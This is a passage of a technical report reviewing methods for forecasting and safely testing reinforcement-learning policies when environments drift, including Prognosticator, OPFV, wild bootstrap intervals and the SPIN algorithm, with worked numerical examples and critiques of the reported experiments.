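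The user also has to know εP and εR for future episodes, which cannot be learned from the records. Khetarpal and colleagues note that in many real settings the changes may be too large to assume slow drift. Limits of this general kind are still useful for methods that prepare for the worst permitted shift instead of predicting the actual one.

### Assuming that performance follows a curve

The worst case requires every small change to push performance in the same direction. Real changes may partly cancel out, and a user may care only about their combined effect on the return. Chandak and colleagues therefore drop the limits on the environment and make an assumption about performance itself:

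ρ(π, i) = φ(i)w

Here φ(i) is a list of chosen functions of the episode number, and w is a list of weights estimated from the data. If the functions are 1 and i, performance follows a straight line. Sines and cosines allow it to rise and fall in cycles. If the only function is the constant 1, performance never changes, which is the assumption of the tests for fixed environments. In any episode, the environment may be better or worse for the policy than the curve indicates, as long as these deviations average zero and are independent of one another.

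The paper calls this "smooth performance", but smoothness alone would not be enough for a forecast, because a smooth curve can turn downwards just after the last recorded episode. A forecast is possible because the curve has a known form, with a fixed number of weights, that holds for both past and future. This must also be true for every policy under comparison. If a clinic can no longer obtain a drug that only the candidate policy uses, the candidate's curve stops following its earlier form, even though the baseline's curve is unaffected.

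Chandak and colleagues suggest that some kinds of performance probably change gradually, such as the effect of a treatment on a patient, the usefulness of recommendations as a person's interests shift, and the quality of a robot's control as its battery ages. They also list cases where the assumption fails, such as a robot that is damaged or given an entirely new task. Long periods pose a less obvious problem. Because the number of functions stays fixed as the records grow, the trend must then have some global pattern, such as a repeating cycle.

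One reviewer wrote that it was unclear how many real problems would satisfy the smoothness properties that Chandak and colleagues require. Another had no good intuition for what the assumption implies about drift in the transitions and rewards. These doubts seem fair. The examples are plausible, but Chandak and colleagues test the method only in simulators and acknowledge that performance in their own diabetes simulator can violate the assumption. Shimizu and colleagues object more generally that a simple regression on the period number predicts the future poorly and can be badly biased.

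Chandak and colleagues recommend checking the form with a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the fitted curve with the data. The test can detect a form that fits past data badly, but two forms can fit equally well and still give different forecasts. Suppose performance has risen from 0.50 to 0.60 over 100 days. A straight line fits, and so does the first quarter of a wave that repeats every 400 days. Over those 100 days the curves are never more than about 0.02 apart, which is far too close to distinguish if daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.2. The line predicts 0.61 for day 110 and the wave predicts 0.60, but for day 200 they predict 0.70 and 0.50. The assumption is therefore much easier to defend for a forecast of a few days than for one of several months.

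### The premises of a forecast-based guarantee

With this assumption in place, the general premises given at the start of the report become more specific. A guarantee based on a forecast needs all six of the following:

1. **The action probabilities are known and cover the candidate's actions.** A program can record its own probabilities. A doctor's usually have to be estimated, and Chandak and colleagues warn that this can introduce bias and lead to more unsafe deployments.
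2. **The form of the trend is right up to the deployment date.** It must hold for the candidate and the baseline, from the first record to episode k+h. The data can test it only up to episode k.
3. **The errors are independent.** An illness that lowers a patient's returns for a week would break this premise, because one bad day would make another more likely.
4. **The policy does not cause the drift.** If it does, the past trend partly reflects the behaviour policy's actions and may not continue under the candidate.
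5. **There are enough data.** The theorem behind the method says that coverage approaches the promised level as the number of episodes grows without limit. It gives no number at which coverage is good enough.
6. **The search has not touched the test data.** This is the same as in a fixed environment.

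## Forecasting how a policy will perform

If a policy's performance follows a curve of known form, a user can forecast it in two stages. The user first estimates what the policy would have scored in each past episode, using importance weighting, and then fits a curve to these scores by regression and extends it to episode k+h. This doesn't require a model of the environment, because the regression uses only one number per episode, however many states and actions there are.

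### From past scores to a forecast

The tests for a fixed environment average the weighted returns of all episodes. Forecasting requires a separate return for each episode, in order, to show how performance changes over time. Each estimate then uses only one episode, so it is very noisy. In the earlier two-dose example, the candidate's estimated performance is 0.25 on a low-dose day and 2.1 on a high-dose day, although its true performance is 0.62 every day. To reduce this noise, Chandak and colleagues weight each reward only by the decisions up to that point in the episode, since later decisions cannot have affected it.

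Let Y be the column of k scores, and let Φ be a table whose row i contains φ(i), the values of the chosen functions for episode i. The forecast is

φ(k+h)(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY

The coefficients (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the scores. Multiplying them by φ(k+h) gives the curve's value at the future episode.

Suppose a candidate policy scores 10, 9.6, 9.1, 8.7 and 8.2 in five episodes, while the baseline scores 8.5 in each. The candidate's average is 9.12, so comparing averages favours switching to it. But its scores fall by about 0.45 per episode, and a straight line fitted to them gives 7.32 for episode 7, well below the baseline.

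The same forecast equals the sum of the five scores multiplied by −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, respectively. The negative multipliers mean that a better score in episode 1 lowers the forecast, which makes sense because a higher starting point implies a steeper decline. If the errors in the scores are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the forecast is three times that of the average of the five scores.

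The functions in φ are called basis functions. If the only basis function is a constant, every score is multiplied by 1/k and the forecast is the plain average, as in a fixed environment. A Fourier basis adds sines and cosines of several frequencies to the constant, so the curve can bend.

Waves repeat, however, so the user has to choose their length carefully. If the longest wave in the example lasts five episodes, the curve starts again when the records end, so the forecast for episode 7 is the fitted value for episode 2. With one sine and one cosine of that length, that value is 9.85.

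### From marketing data to Prognosticator

Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) were the first to try forecasts of this kind, in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*. They used three years of website data from an Adobe customer. The policy chose which promotion to show each visitor, and its performance was measured in orders per visit. Performance in the first 500 days differed significantly from performance in the next 500. Because an average over the past always lags behind such a trend, they proposed treating the performance scores as a time series and predicting the next value. They used ARIMA, a standard family of models that predict a series from its own recent values.

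They compared this with the plain average on marketing data from three companies and on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The car's acceleration fell by about 31% over 20,000 episodes, to imitate wear. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) in the units of each data set.

| Data | Drift | Forecast | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | strong | 17.2 | 68.2 |
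| Marketing, company 1 | strong | 0.0033 | 0.0068 |
| Marketing, company 2 | mild | 0.00025 | 0.00029 |
| Marketing, company 3 | little | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Forecasting predicted performance better than averaging the whole history where there was drift, and no worse where there was little. But nobody knows a policy's true performance on real records, so Thomas and colleagues scored each prediction against the next importance-weighted estimate. Those estimates are noisy, so the errors are useful only for comparing the two methods. The predictions were also for just one step ahead, and an average over the whole history is about the weakest baseline for a series with a trend.

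*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) replaced ARIMA with the least-squares formula and used the forecast to search for a better policy. Its algorithm, Prognosticator, calculates how a small change in the policy would alter each past score, and from that how it would alter the forecast. It then changes the policy in the direction that raises the forecast. Because a new policy stays in use until the next update, the algorithm maximises the average forecast over that period.

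Prognosticator has an ordinary version, which fits the curve to the importance-weighted scores as above, and a weighted version. The weighted version fits the curve to the raw returns but weights each episode in proportion to its importance weight. If the candidate would almost never have acted as recorded in an episode, that episode has very little influence on the weighted fit, whereas in the ordinary version it enters as a misleading score near zero. Chandak and colleagues prove that in a fixed environment both versions converge on the true performance as data accumulate. The ordinary version is also unbiased, while the weighted version has some bias but less noise.

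Both versions of Prognosticator were tested on simulated diabetes treatment, a recommender system whose user has seasonal tastes, and a task with a moving goal. They were compared with a method that learns only from the newest data and one that weights all past data equally. Without drift, the equal-weight method did best on the recommender and moving-goal tasks. As drift became faster, the performance of both comparison methods fell quickly on these two tasks, while Prognosticator's held up better.

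The diabetes task was harder because a dose can take any value in a range, which makes importance weights vary enormously. On this task, the ordinary version did no better than giving all data equal influence, and only the weighted version followed the drift well. This matters for medicine because the later safety test uses the ordinary version.

The results for each algorithm come from the best of 2,000 combinations of settings. In their later paper on safe policy improvement, Chandak and colleagues warn that best results show what an algorithm can achieve rather than what it is likely to achieve. They also write that using Prognosticator on safety-critical problems would be irresponsible because it has no safety guarantee.

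### Other ways to use old data

The simplest alternative is a sliding window, which averages only the latest scores. In the five-score example, a window of two episodes gives 8.45 and a window of three gives 8.67, so the window length determines whether the candidate beats the baseline's 8.5. Both are far above the straight-line forecast of 7.32. A window is appropriate if performance has been constant since the window began and stays constant until episode k+h. Under a steady trend, a narrower window reduces the lag but leaves fewer scores to average.

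Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, measured how much harm reusing old data does. They divided film ratings from the MovieLens website into 24 periods of 60 days and estimated a policy's value in the current period. When they added data from just one earlier period, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

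The regression-assisted doubly robust estimator uses old data only to train a model that predicts rewards. The estimate is the average reward the model predicts for the candidate policy, plus the importance-weighted average of the model's errors on new data. This second term corrects the estimate when the model is out of date, so old data can add noise but not bias.

The noise is usually smaller too, because the weights now multiply the model's prediction errors instead of whole rewards. On a high-dose day in the two-dose example, a return of 0.7 with a weight of 3 contributes 2.1. If the model had predicted 0.65, the weighted error would be 0.15. A final regression on the new data rescales the model's predictions, which limits the damage from a poor model but adds a small bias that shrinks in proportion to the number of new records.

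For large samples, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a valid 95% confidence interval. In the experiments, these intervals had the desired coverage and were narrower than those from methods that ignored old data. The method requires the environment to stay fixed within each period, and the user has to know when it changes. More importantly for a safety guarantee, the confidence interval is for the policy's value in the latest period and does not bound its value in episode k+h.

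Liu and colleagues also fitted a curve through the estimates for successive intervals to forecast the next one. Their estimator gave the lowest error except on MovieLens with small samples. Some sliding-window estimates that were accurate for the current interval still led to poor forecasts. The researchers suspect that the regression averages out random noise but cannot remove bias. If so, bias matters more in estimates used for forecasting than in estimates of present performance.

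Shimizu and colleagues look for past dates that resemble the future one instead of fitting a trend. Their OPFV (Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value) splits the expected reward q for action a in situation x at time t into two parts:

q(x, t, a) = g(x, c(t), a) + u(x, t, a)

Here c(t) is a label such as the weekday or the season, g is the part of the reward that depends on time only through that label, and u is everything else. Any reward can be split this way without further assumptions. OPFV uses the records whose label matches the target date and scales them up to compensate for the records it leaves out. It applies importance weights to the matching records and uses a reward model f to adjust for other changes between the recorded dates and the target date t′.

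Its bias is the average, over matching records, of

[q(x, t, a) − q(x, t′, a)] − [f(x, t, a) − f(x, t′, a)]

The bias is zero if the model correctly predicts how rewards change between dates with the same label, even if it gets the level of the rewards wrong. Suppose a policy scored 0.60 on past Saturdays and will score 0.55 next Saturday. If the model predicts a fall of 0.02, the estimate is 0.58, which is 0.03 too high.

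This condition is weaker than requiring the whole trend to follow a known curve, but the records cannot confirm it either, because the change it concerns is still under way. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that u at a future date cannot be estimated accurately without data from that date or strong assumptions. With a finer label, u has less to account for, but fewer records match. Matching both the weekday and the month, for instance, uses only about one in 84 of a year's records.

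In the simulation, the records covered one year, the target dates fell in the next year, and half of the expected reward depended on which of eight seasons it was. OPFV's estimates followed the seasonal changes, while Prognosticator's had large errors in some seasons. When the seasonal part made up 20% of the reward or less, all the methods performed about equally. The set-up suits OPFV because the seasonal effects repeat exactly from one year to the next.

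Shimizu and colleagues also trained policies on a month of records from the video app Kuaishou and evaluated them on the following month. The reward was watch time divided by video length. Over ten runs, OPFV with a tuned label averaged 1.67 and Prognosticator 1.39, with standard deviations of about 0.6. If the runs were independent, the gap is about one standard error, too small to support the paper's claim that OPFV's values are consistently much higher. A simple reward model that ignores drift scored 1.48, so fitting a trend, as Prognosticator does, showed no advantage on these data.

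### When action probabilities are missing or incomplete

Almost everything above depends on the guarantee's first premise, that the action probabilities are known and cover the candidate's actions. When a doctor made the decisions, an analyst usually has to estimate those probabilities.

*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that badly calibrated estimates of the behaviour policy can make evaluation highly inaccurate, even in a simple navigation task. On its medical data, a method that looks up the most similar recorded cases was better calibrated than more elaborate models and gave better evaluations.

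Errors also multiply over an episode. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) gives a bound on the resulting error, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If every estimated probability is 10% too low, the importance weight is 1.11 times its correct value after one decision and 8.2 times its correct value after twenty.

However, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the same data often give more accurate results than the true ones. In the two-dose example, three of the ten days happened to be high-dose days, and the true probability of 0.2 led to an estimate of 0.805. Using the observed frequency of 0.3 instead gives weights of 4/7 and 2 and an estimate of exactly 0.62, because it corrects for the surplus of high-dose days.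 Estimating the probabilities helps only if the analyst's model includes whatever the doctor was responding to.

Errors in estimating the behaviour policy can cancel in an average but still bias a forecast. Suppose the behaviour policy gave the high dose on 20% of days in the first half of the records and 40% in the second, but the analyst estimates a single rate of 30%. The candidate policy's true performance is 0.62 throughout, but its estimated scores average 0.51 in the first half and 0.73 in the second. The overall average is still correct, but a straight line fitted to the scores rises and forecasts about 0.79 for the next day.

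Actions missing from the logged data can similarly distort the estimate. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, note that large industrial systems often make the same choice every time in a given situation. In their toy example, the old policy always shows one ordering of three items, and the new policy shows that ordering with probability 0.1. Importance weighting leaves out the rewards from the other five orderings, so if all six earned the same, the estimate would be a tenth of the true value.

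Such an underestimate can only make a candidate fail in a fixed environment, but in a forecast it can make a bad candidate pass, because early scores may have negative multipliers. Suppose the behaviour policy did not use some of the candidate's actions until episode 3, so the first two scores in the five-score example come out at 5 and 4.8, half their true values. The straight-line forecast for episode 7 then rises from 7.32 to 11.28, which makes the candidate look much better than the baseline. Cutting off large weighted returns is also safe for an average, but in a forecast it can make a bad candidate pass for the same reason.

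Tanaka and colleagues handle missing orderings by using the randomness in users' clicks. Even when the list never changes, people click on different items, so the ratio of click probabilities under the two policies can replace the usual weight. This works if the value of a click depends only on the item clicked. When a doctor always prescribes the same dose, there is no comparable source of variation.

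The more general remedy is to randomise on purpose. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) stresses that, with finite data, the old policy's action probabilities strongly affect both bias and variance. Prognosticator rewards randomness in its policies partly for this reason, though Chandak and colleagues found that too much slowed adaptation to drift and too little made later estimates noisy.

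Known probabilities are still not enough if the records omit something the policies respond to. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two doses by a fair coin toss, and the candidate gives the low dose to patients who have exercised and the high dose to everyone else. If the records omit exercise, no amount of data can determine how well the candidate would perform.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that records suffice exactly when all the histories they merge have the same importance weight for each action. Here the low dose has weight 2 for patients who exercised and 0 for the rest.

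They also show that records can determine the difference between two policies without determining the performance of either. A drawback of the safety test is that it bounds the candidate and baseline separately, so it cannot take advantage of such cases. Adding as many as 64 categories to each type of record in the Kuaishou data shrank the average range of possible differences between policies by a median of 93%.

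### Where the curve goes after the last record

The second premise, that the trend keeps its form up to the deployment date, is harder to check. In the five-score example, a wave that repeats every twelve episodes fits almost as well as the straight line, and the two never differ by more than 0.06 over the recorded episodes.

| Episode | Straight line | Twelve-episode wave | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
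| 5 (last record) | 8.22 | 8.24 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 7.32 | 8.18 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 6.42 | 9.02 | 8.5 |

For episode 7, the candidate is below the baseline on both curves, so either one leads to the same decision. For episode 9, the curves lead to opposite decisions, and the five scores give no good reason to prefer one over the other.

If the scores are precise, a goodness-of-fit test can rule out the five-episode wave described earlier, which misses two of the five scores by more than 0.4. The test can distinguish the straight line from the twelve-episode wave only if the noise is tiny. Importance-weighted scores are usually so noisy that many different curves pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a curve is right in the cases where a user most needs reassurance.

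A better check is to hide the latest episodes, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. Thomas and colleagues did this one step at a time. A clinic that wants to forecast 30 days ahead should test forecasts at that range, but nine months of daily records contain only about eight separate 30-day periods to predict.

Chandak and colleagues suggest that goodness-of-fit tests could also help choose the model. The user should make that choice using the search data, because trying ten bases on the test data is no safer than trying ten candidate policies on it.

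A cautious user can instead list several plausible curves in advance and switch only if the candidate passes the safety test under all of them. If at least one curve on the list is right and its test has failure probability α, the whole procedure fails with probability at most α, because a bad candidate would have to pass that test too. However, the procedure refuses to switch more often, especially when forecasting distant episodes, where plausible curves spread apart.

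## Putting a confidence interval on the forecast and testing with it

In the five-score example, a straight line forecasts 7.32 for the candidate in episode 7. That forecast may be far from the truth, so a safety test needs a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline. Chandak and colleagues knew of no way to bound such forecasts when they wrote their 2020 paper on safe policy improvement. They adapted the wild bootstrap, a resampling technique from econometrics, and built the bounds into a Seldonian algorithm called SPIN.

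### Why the standard interval fails

The textbook confidence interval for a regression forecast uses the errors (the differences between the scores and the fitted curve) to estimate one standard deviation for all episodes, and takes its width from Student's t distribution. The interval is exact if the errors are independent, equally variable and normally distributed, but importance-weighted scores are usually neither equally variable nor normal.

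The variability of the scores changes whenever the behaviour policy does. In the two-dose example, the candidate scores 0.25 on low-dose days and 2.1 on high-dose days, with a standard deviation of 0.74. If the behaviour policy chose by coin toss, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Statisticians call this heteroskedasticity. Suppose a clinic chose the dose by coin toss in the first three of five episodes, then gave the high dose one time in five in the last two. The straight-line forecast for episode 7 depends most on the latest scores, which are the noisiest. An interval that assumed equal variability would be about a quarter too narrow.

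The scores are also skewed, since most are small and a few are very large. In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues tested how this affects a plain average by drawing samples from a similarly skewed distribution. With small samples, 95% lower bounds from a t-test exceeded the true mean less than 5% of the time. A sample that misses the large values has a low average, so its lower bound is too low, which is a safe error.

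A forecast can turn this into an unsafe error. Early scores often have negative multipliers, so if the early records happen to miss the large values, the forecast is too high. The errors also look too small, and together these make the lower bound too high.

Finally, a clinic can't repeat the same months many times to measure directly how much the forecast varies. Each day happens once, often with its own environment, and yields one score per policy. Any estimate of the forecast's uncertainty therefore has to come from the scatter within that single series of scores.

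### The wild bootstrap step by step

The wild bootstrap creates many artificial histories from the real one by flipping the signs of the errors at random. A series of k scores can produce up to 2^k histories, and Chandak and colleagues report that this seemingly unreasonable property led the statistician Enno Mammen to call the method "wild". For a 95% interval it works as follows:

1. Fit the curve to the k scores by least squares and forecast episode k+h.
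2. Subtract the fitted value from each score to get the errors e₁ to e_k.
3. Compute the forecast's standard error, ŝ = √(Σ aᵢ²eᵢ²), where aᵢ is the multiplier of score i in the forecast.
4. Toss a fair coin for each episode and flip the sign of its error if the coin lands tails. Add the resulting errors to the fitted curve to make a new series of scores.
5. Fit the curve to the new series, and compute a new forecast and a new standard error ŝ*.
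6. Compute t* = (new forecast − original forecast)/ŝ*.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 many times and sort the values of t*. The lower bound is the original forecast minus ŝ times the 97.5th percentile of t*. The upper bound is the original forecast minus ŝ times the 2.5th percentile, which is negative.

The scores in the earlier five-episode series lie almost exactly on a line. A noisier series with the same fitted line is 9.8, 9.9, 8.9, 9.0 and 8.0. The forecast for episode 7 is again 7.32, with a standard error of 0.334. Suppose the coin lands tails for episodes 1 and 5.

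| Episode | Score | Fitted line | Error | Error after the coin toss | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 10.02 | −0.22 | +0.22 | 10.24 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 9.57 | +0.33 | +0.33 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 9.12 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 8.90 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 8.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 | 9.00 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.22 | −0.22 | +0.22 | 8.44 |

A line fitted to the new scores forecasts 7.50 with a standard error of 0.136, so t* = (7.50 − 7.32)/0.136, or about 1.3. Five episodes allow only 32 possible sign patterns, and their values of t* range from −3.98 to 3.98. Because 2.5% of 32 is less than one, the 97.5th percentile is the largest value. The interval is 7.32 ± 3.98 × 0.334, or 5.99 to 8.65. With the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96, the interval would be about half as wide.

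The method works because the true value is known in the artificial histories. Each history scatters around the original fitted line, so its true value is the original forecast, and t* is the number of standard errors by which the new forecast misses it. If forecasts in the artificial histories are often three standard errors too high, the real forecast may be too. Dividing each miss by the standard error of its own series is called studentising. It matters because the standard errors of the 32 series range from 0.07 to 0.39, and the real one could also be misleadingly small.

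Since every error stays with its own episode, each episode remains about as noisy in the artificial histories as it was in the real one. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), the wild bootstrap is mainly used for accurate inference when the errors differ in size in an unknown way. The survey adds that the usual robust standard errors can be far too small in limited samples.

Sign-flipping does not reproduce skewness, however. Chandak and colleagues choose it because the flipped errors average zero and keep the same even moments, such as the variance, but their third moment, which measures skewness, becomes zero. Every pattern of signs also has an opposite pattern with the opposite t*, so the interval is symmetric around the forecast, apart from chance in the sampling of patterns. The wild bootstrap therefore handles unequal variability well but does little about skewed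 errors, which were one reason not to use the standard interval.

### Other ways of resampling

The bootstrap has several more familiar forms, and Chandak and colleagues give a reason for rejecting each:

- **Resampling pairs** draws episodes at random with replacement, each with its number and score. Episode numbers are not random, however. They come in a fixed order, once each, whereas a resampled series might contain episode 5 three times and episode 1 not at all.
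- **Resampling residuals** keeps the episode numbers and shuffles the errors among them. This assumes that all errors come from the same distribution. In the clinic that changed its dosing, shuffling would move large errors from the last two episodes to the first three, where such errors could not have occurred.
- **Resampling blocks** moves whole stretches of consecutive episodes, which preserves dependence between neighbouring days. But it assumes a process whose behaviour does not change over time.

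They also argue that bootstrap intervals can become accurate faster than the standard t-interval as data grows. With n observations, the gap between stated and actual coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for the t-interval, but can shrink as fast as 1/n^1.5 for bootstrap intervals. At that faster rate, four times as much data would cut the gap to an eighth instead of a half. These rates describe large samples and do not give the size of the gap for any particular n.

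### The coverage theorem

Chandak and colleagues prove that as the number of past episodes k grows without limit,

Pr( lower bound ≤ ρ(π, k+h) ≤ upper bound ) → 1 − α

where the bounds use the α/2 and 1 − α/2 percentiles of t*. Two of the theorem's four conditions are familiar premises of a forecast-based guarantee: performance keeps following φ(i)w up to episode k+h, and the episodes are independent (correlated errors need separate treatment). The theorem also requires every behaviour policy to have given every action in every state a probability above some fixed number c > 0, and the functions in φ to form a Fourier basis of fixed size.

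The proof relies mainly on a result by Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen (2019), in *Asymptotic theory and wild bootstrap inference with clustered errors*. It gives conditions under which the distribution of t* approaches that of the real t, which is the real forecast's error divided by ŝ. The result covers regression coefficients and fixed combinations of them, such as the forecast φ(k+h)w. Chandak and colleagues check that importance-weighted scores meet the conditions. The errors average zero because the weights are unbiased, and they are bounded because rewards are bounded and no recorded action had a probability below c.

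The bound on the errors can be very large. If c is 0.1 and an episode has ten decisions, an importance weight can reach ten billion. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that a sign-flipping bootstrap fails if the errors have infinite variance, however much data there is. Bounded errors have finite variance, but with a bound this large and only a few hundred episodes, they may behave much as if their variance were infinite, because the rare scores that account for most of the variance will probably not have appeared yet.

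The interval's reliability also depends on the basis having a fixed size. A user who doubts that a simple curve fits may want to add more waves, but *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Linear Regressions with Many Covariates* (2025) cites a result that the ordinary wild bootstrap is valid only if the number of fitted coefficients becomes negligible relative to the number of observations. Adding waves when the record is short therefore makes the interval less reliable, even though it makes the assumption about the curve more believable. The basis as printed in the paper also needs the episode number to be rescaled first, because its waves, sin(2πnx) and cos(2πnx), each have the same value at every whole number x.

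Even when all four conditions hold, the interval covers only expected performance. Suppose the forecast is 0.62 with an interval of 0.59 to 0.65, and daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.2. A daily return of 0.3 or 0.9 would be unremarkable and would not contradict the interval. The interval also leaves out deviations from the curve on days when the environment is unusually good or bad for the policy. The pseudocode misleadingly calls the function that computes the bounds "prediction interval", a term that in statistics usually means an interval for the next individual outcome.

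The interval also doesn't account for a wrong choice of curve, so it can be narrow even when another curve that fits the scores about as well gives a very different forecast. In the original five-score series, the scores lie very close to the straight line, so the wild bootstrap gives a narrow interval for episode 9, from 6.24 to 6.60. The twelve-episode wave fits those scores almost as well but forecasts 9.02.

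### How far to trust the interval with few episodes

The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular number of episodes, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrap intervals have no guaranteed coverage with finite data. A reviewer of their paper asked what happens if the artificial series are misleading, and how much data the method needs to be safe. The theorem doesn't settle either question, so the evidence has to come from simulations and from studies of the wild bootstrap in other fields.

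The most discouraging results come from *How Reliable are Bootstrap-based Heteroskedasticity Robust Tests?* (Pötscher and Preinerstorfer, 2020), which examined 960 combinations of test statistic and wild bootstrap method with samples of 10, 20 and 30 observations. For each combination, they looked for the pattern of unequal error sizes that would cause the most false rejections. With ten observations and a 5% level, 826 of the 960 combinations had at least one regression problem in which some pattern of error sizes pushed the rate of false rejections arbitrarily close to 100%. No combination was reliable at both the 5% and 10% levels for all three sample sizes. Two were reliable for all three sizes at the 5% level, and both replaced the coin toss with a distribution proposed by Mammen, which preserves skewness.

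These are worst cases over many regression problems, and regression on a smooth trend in episode number may not be one of the bad ones. A user can check this before collecting any data, because the episode numbers and the basis are known in advance. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer provide software for this check, and recommend a different approach that adjusts the cut-off until the worst-case error rate is acceptable.

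The wild bootstrap does less badly on more typical problems. *From Replications to Revelations* (Kranz, 2024) simulated new data for 608 regressions, each with at most 1,000 observations, from published economics papers. On the subset where Kranz tried the wild bootstrap, it did better than the robust standard errors economists normally use, but worse than methods that account for how unevenly the observations influence the estimate.

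That unevenness is considerable in forecasts. Kranz proposes a measure that converts it into an effective number of observations. In the five-score example, the last score has more than half of the total influence, and the five episodes count as only 2.6. For a straight-line forecast just beyond the end of a long record, the effective number is about 45% of the actual number. A clinic with 100 test days should therefore judge its interval as if it had only about 45.

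### The complete algorithm

In each round, SPIN first deploys the current policy for h episodes and records the probability of every action. It then splits these episodes between a search set and a test set, which both keep their episodes from earlier rounds. Reusing old test episodes saves data but makes successive tests less independent.

The search looks for the policy whose forecast has the highest lower bound, rather than the highest forecast, because a policy with a high but very uncertain forecast would fail the test anyway. Like Prognosticator, it adjusts the policy step by step, but in the direction that raises the lower bound, which requires computing how each small change would affect every artificial history. To save computation, the search skips studentising and takes percentiles of the new forecasts directly. This makes the bounds less accurate, but the guarantee depends only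 on the test. Both algorithms also reward policies for keeping some randomness.

SPIN computes studentised bounds from the test set, each with a failure probability of α/2. As usual, the candidate passes only if its lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound. If it does not pass, SPIN returns to the original baseline, even if an earlier candidate had replaced it. With the noisy five-score series, a candidate's lower bound is 1.33 below its forecast, so it would need a forecast above 9.83 to pass against a baseline known to score exactly 8.5.

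When a policy will run for h episodes before the next update, SPIN applies these bounds to the policy's average performance over those episodes. Beating the baseline on average is a weaker requirement than beating it in every episode. Suppose a candidate's advantage over the baseline is 0.11 in the first episode and falls by 0.02 each episode. Over eight episodes the advantage averages 0.04, so the candidate is better on average, although it is worse than the baseline in the last two episodes.

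### The experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulated problems, each with no drift and with drift at three speeds. In the first, a recommender system serves a user whose interest in each product rises and falls with the seasons, and the baseline recommends each product in proportion to the user's initial interest. The second uses the diabetes simulator described earlier, with the patient's characteristics swinging between two settings, and the baseline is a dosing rule that is nearly ideal for the first day. In both problems, the baseline starts out good and becomes outdated.

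The target failure probability was 5%. The main comparison was with the 2015 improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, which tests the candidate's average over past episodes and so assumes no drift. Chandak and colleagues ran each algorithm with 1,000 combinations of settings at each speed and averaged the results over all combinations, since a user would not know the best settings in advance. They ran ten trials per combination for the recommender but only one for diabetes, because that simulation is slow.

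The table shows how often each method used a policy worse than the baseline in the recommender problem, with the average normalised gain over the baseline in brackets.

| Method | No drift | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
| Test that assumes no drift | 0.0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |
| Forecast with no test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |

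Under drift, SPIN was much safer than the test that assumes no drift, and it gained more than twice as much. SPIN's safety comes mainly from its test. An algorithm that forecast in the same way but deployed its candidates without testing them chose a worse policy almost 40% of the time, and its gains were no larger than SPIN's at speeds 1 and 2. Changing what SPIN searched for made little difference. When Chandak and colleagues made it search for the highest forecast instead of the highest lower bound, it failed 4.9%, 6.3% and 7.1% of the time at the three speeds, and its gains were equal or slightly larger.

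How the data was split mattered somewhat more. With only a quarter of the data in the test set, failures fell to between 3.6% and 5.4%, but the gains also fell because fewer candidates passed.

Chandak and colleagues fairly describe SPIN's failure rate as near the 5% target, but the bounds probably fall short of their stated coverage. The test is strict because it requires that the two bounds not overlap. If the two forecasts had equal, independent and normal errors, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would pass only about 0.3% of the time. SPIN's failure rate without drift, 0.0%, is consistent with this, but its rates with drift, 4.7% to 6.6%, are far higher. The pseudocode also halves α once more than the text does, so if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the effective target was 2.5%.

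SPIN reused its test data, and Chandak and colleagues deliberately chose small bases that could not match the trend exactly. Either or both could explain the gap.

The failure rates are averages over 1,000 combinations of settings. Some combinations may have failed much more often than 5%, and anyone who uses SPIN has to pick one. The rates also include periods when the baseline stayed in use, so the share of switches that did harm must be higher than the rates themselves. The forecasts extended at most eight episodes ahead, which gave different curves little time to diverge.

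In the diabetes simulation, SPIN again kept its failure rate near 5%, while the test that assumes no drift again failed far more often. The two algorithms had similar gains, because the no-drift test sometimes found better policies than SPIN but lost that advantage by deploying harmful ones. The simulation violates the assumption about the performance curve. The patient's characteristics swing regularly, but they enter a set of nonlinear equations, so no policy's performance follows a simple wave exactly. SPIN's success is some evidence that an approximate curve is good enough, but the violation was mild, since performance still changed gradually and in a repeating pattern.

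The failure rates for diabetes are also less certain. Nobody can calculate a policy's true performance in the simulator, so Chandak and colleagues had to estimate which policies were worse by comparing average returns.

### Why slow drift was the most dangerous

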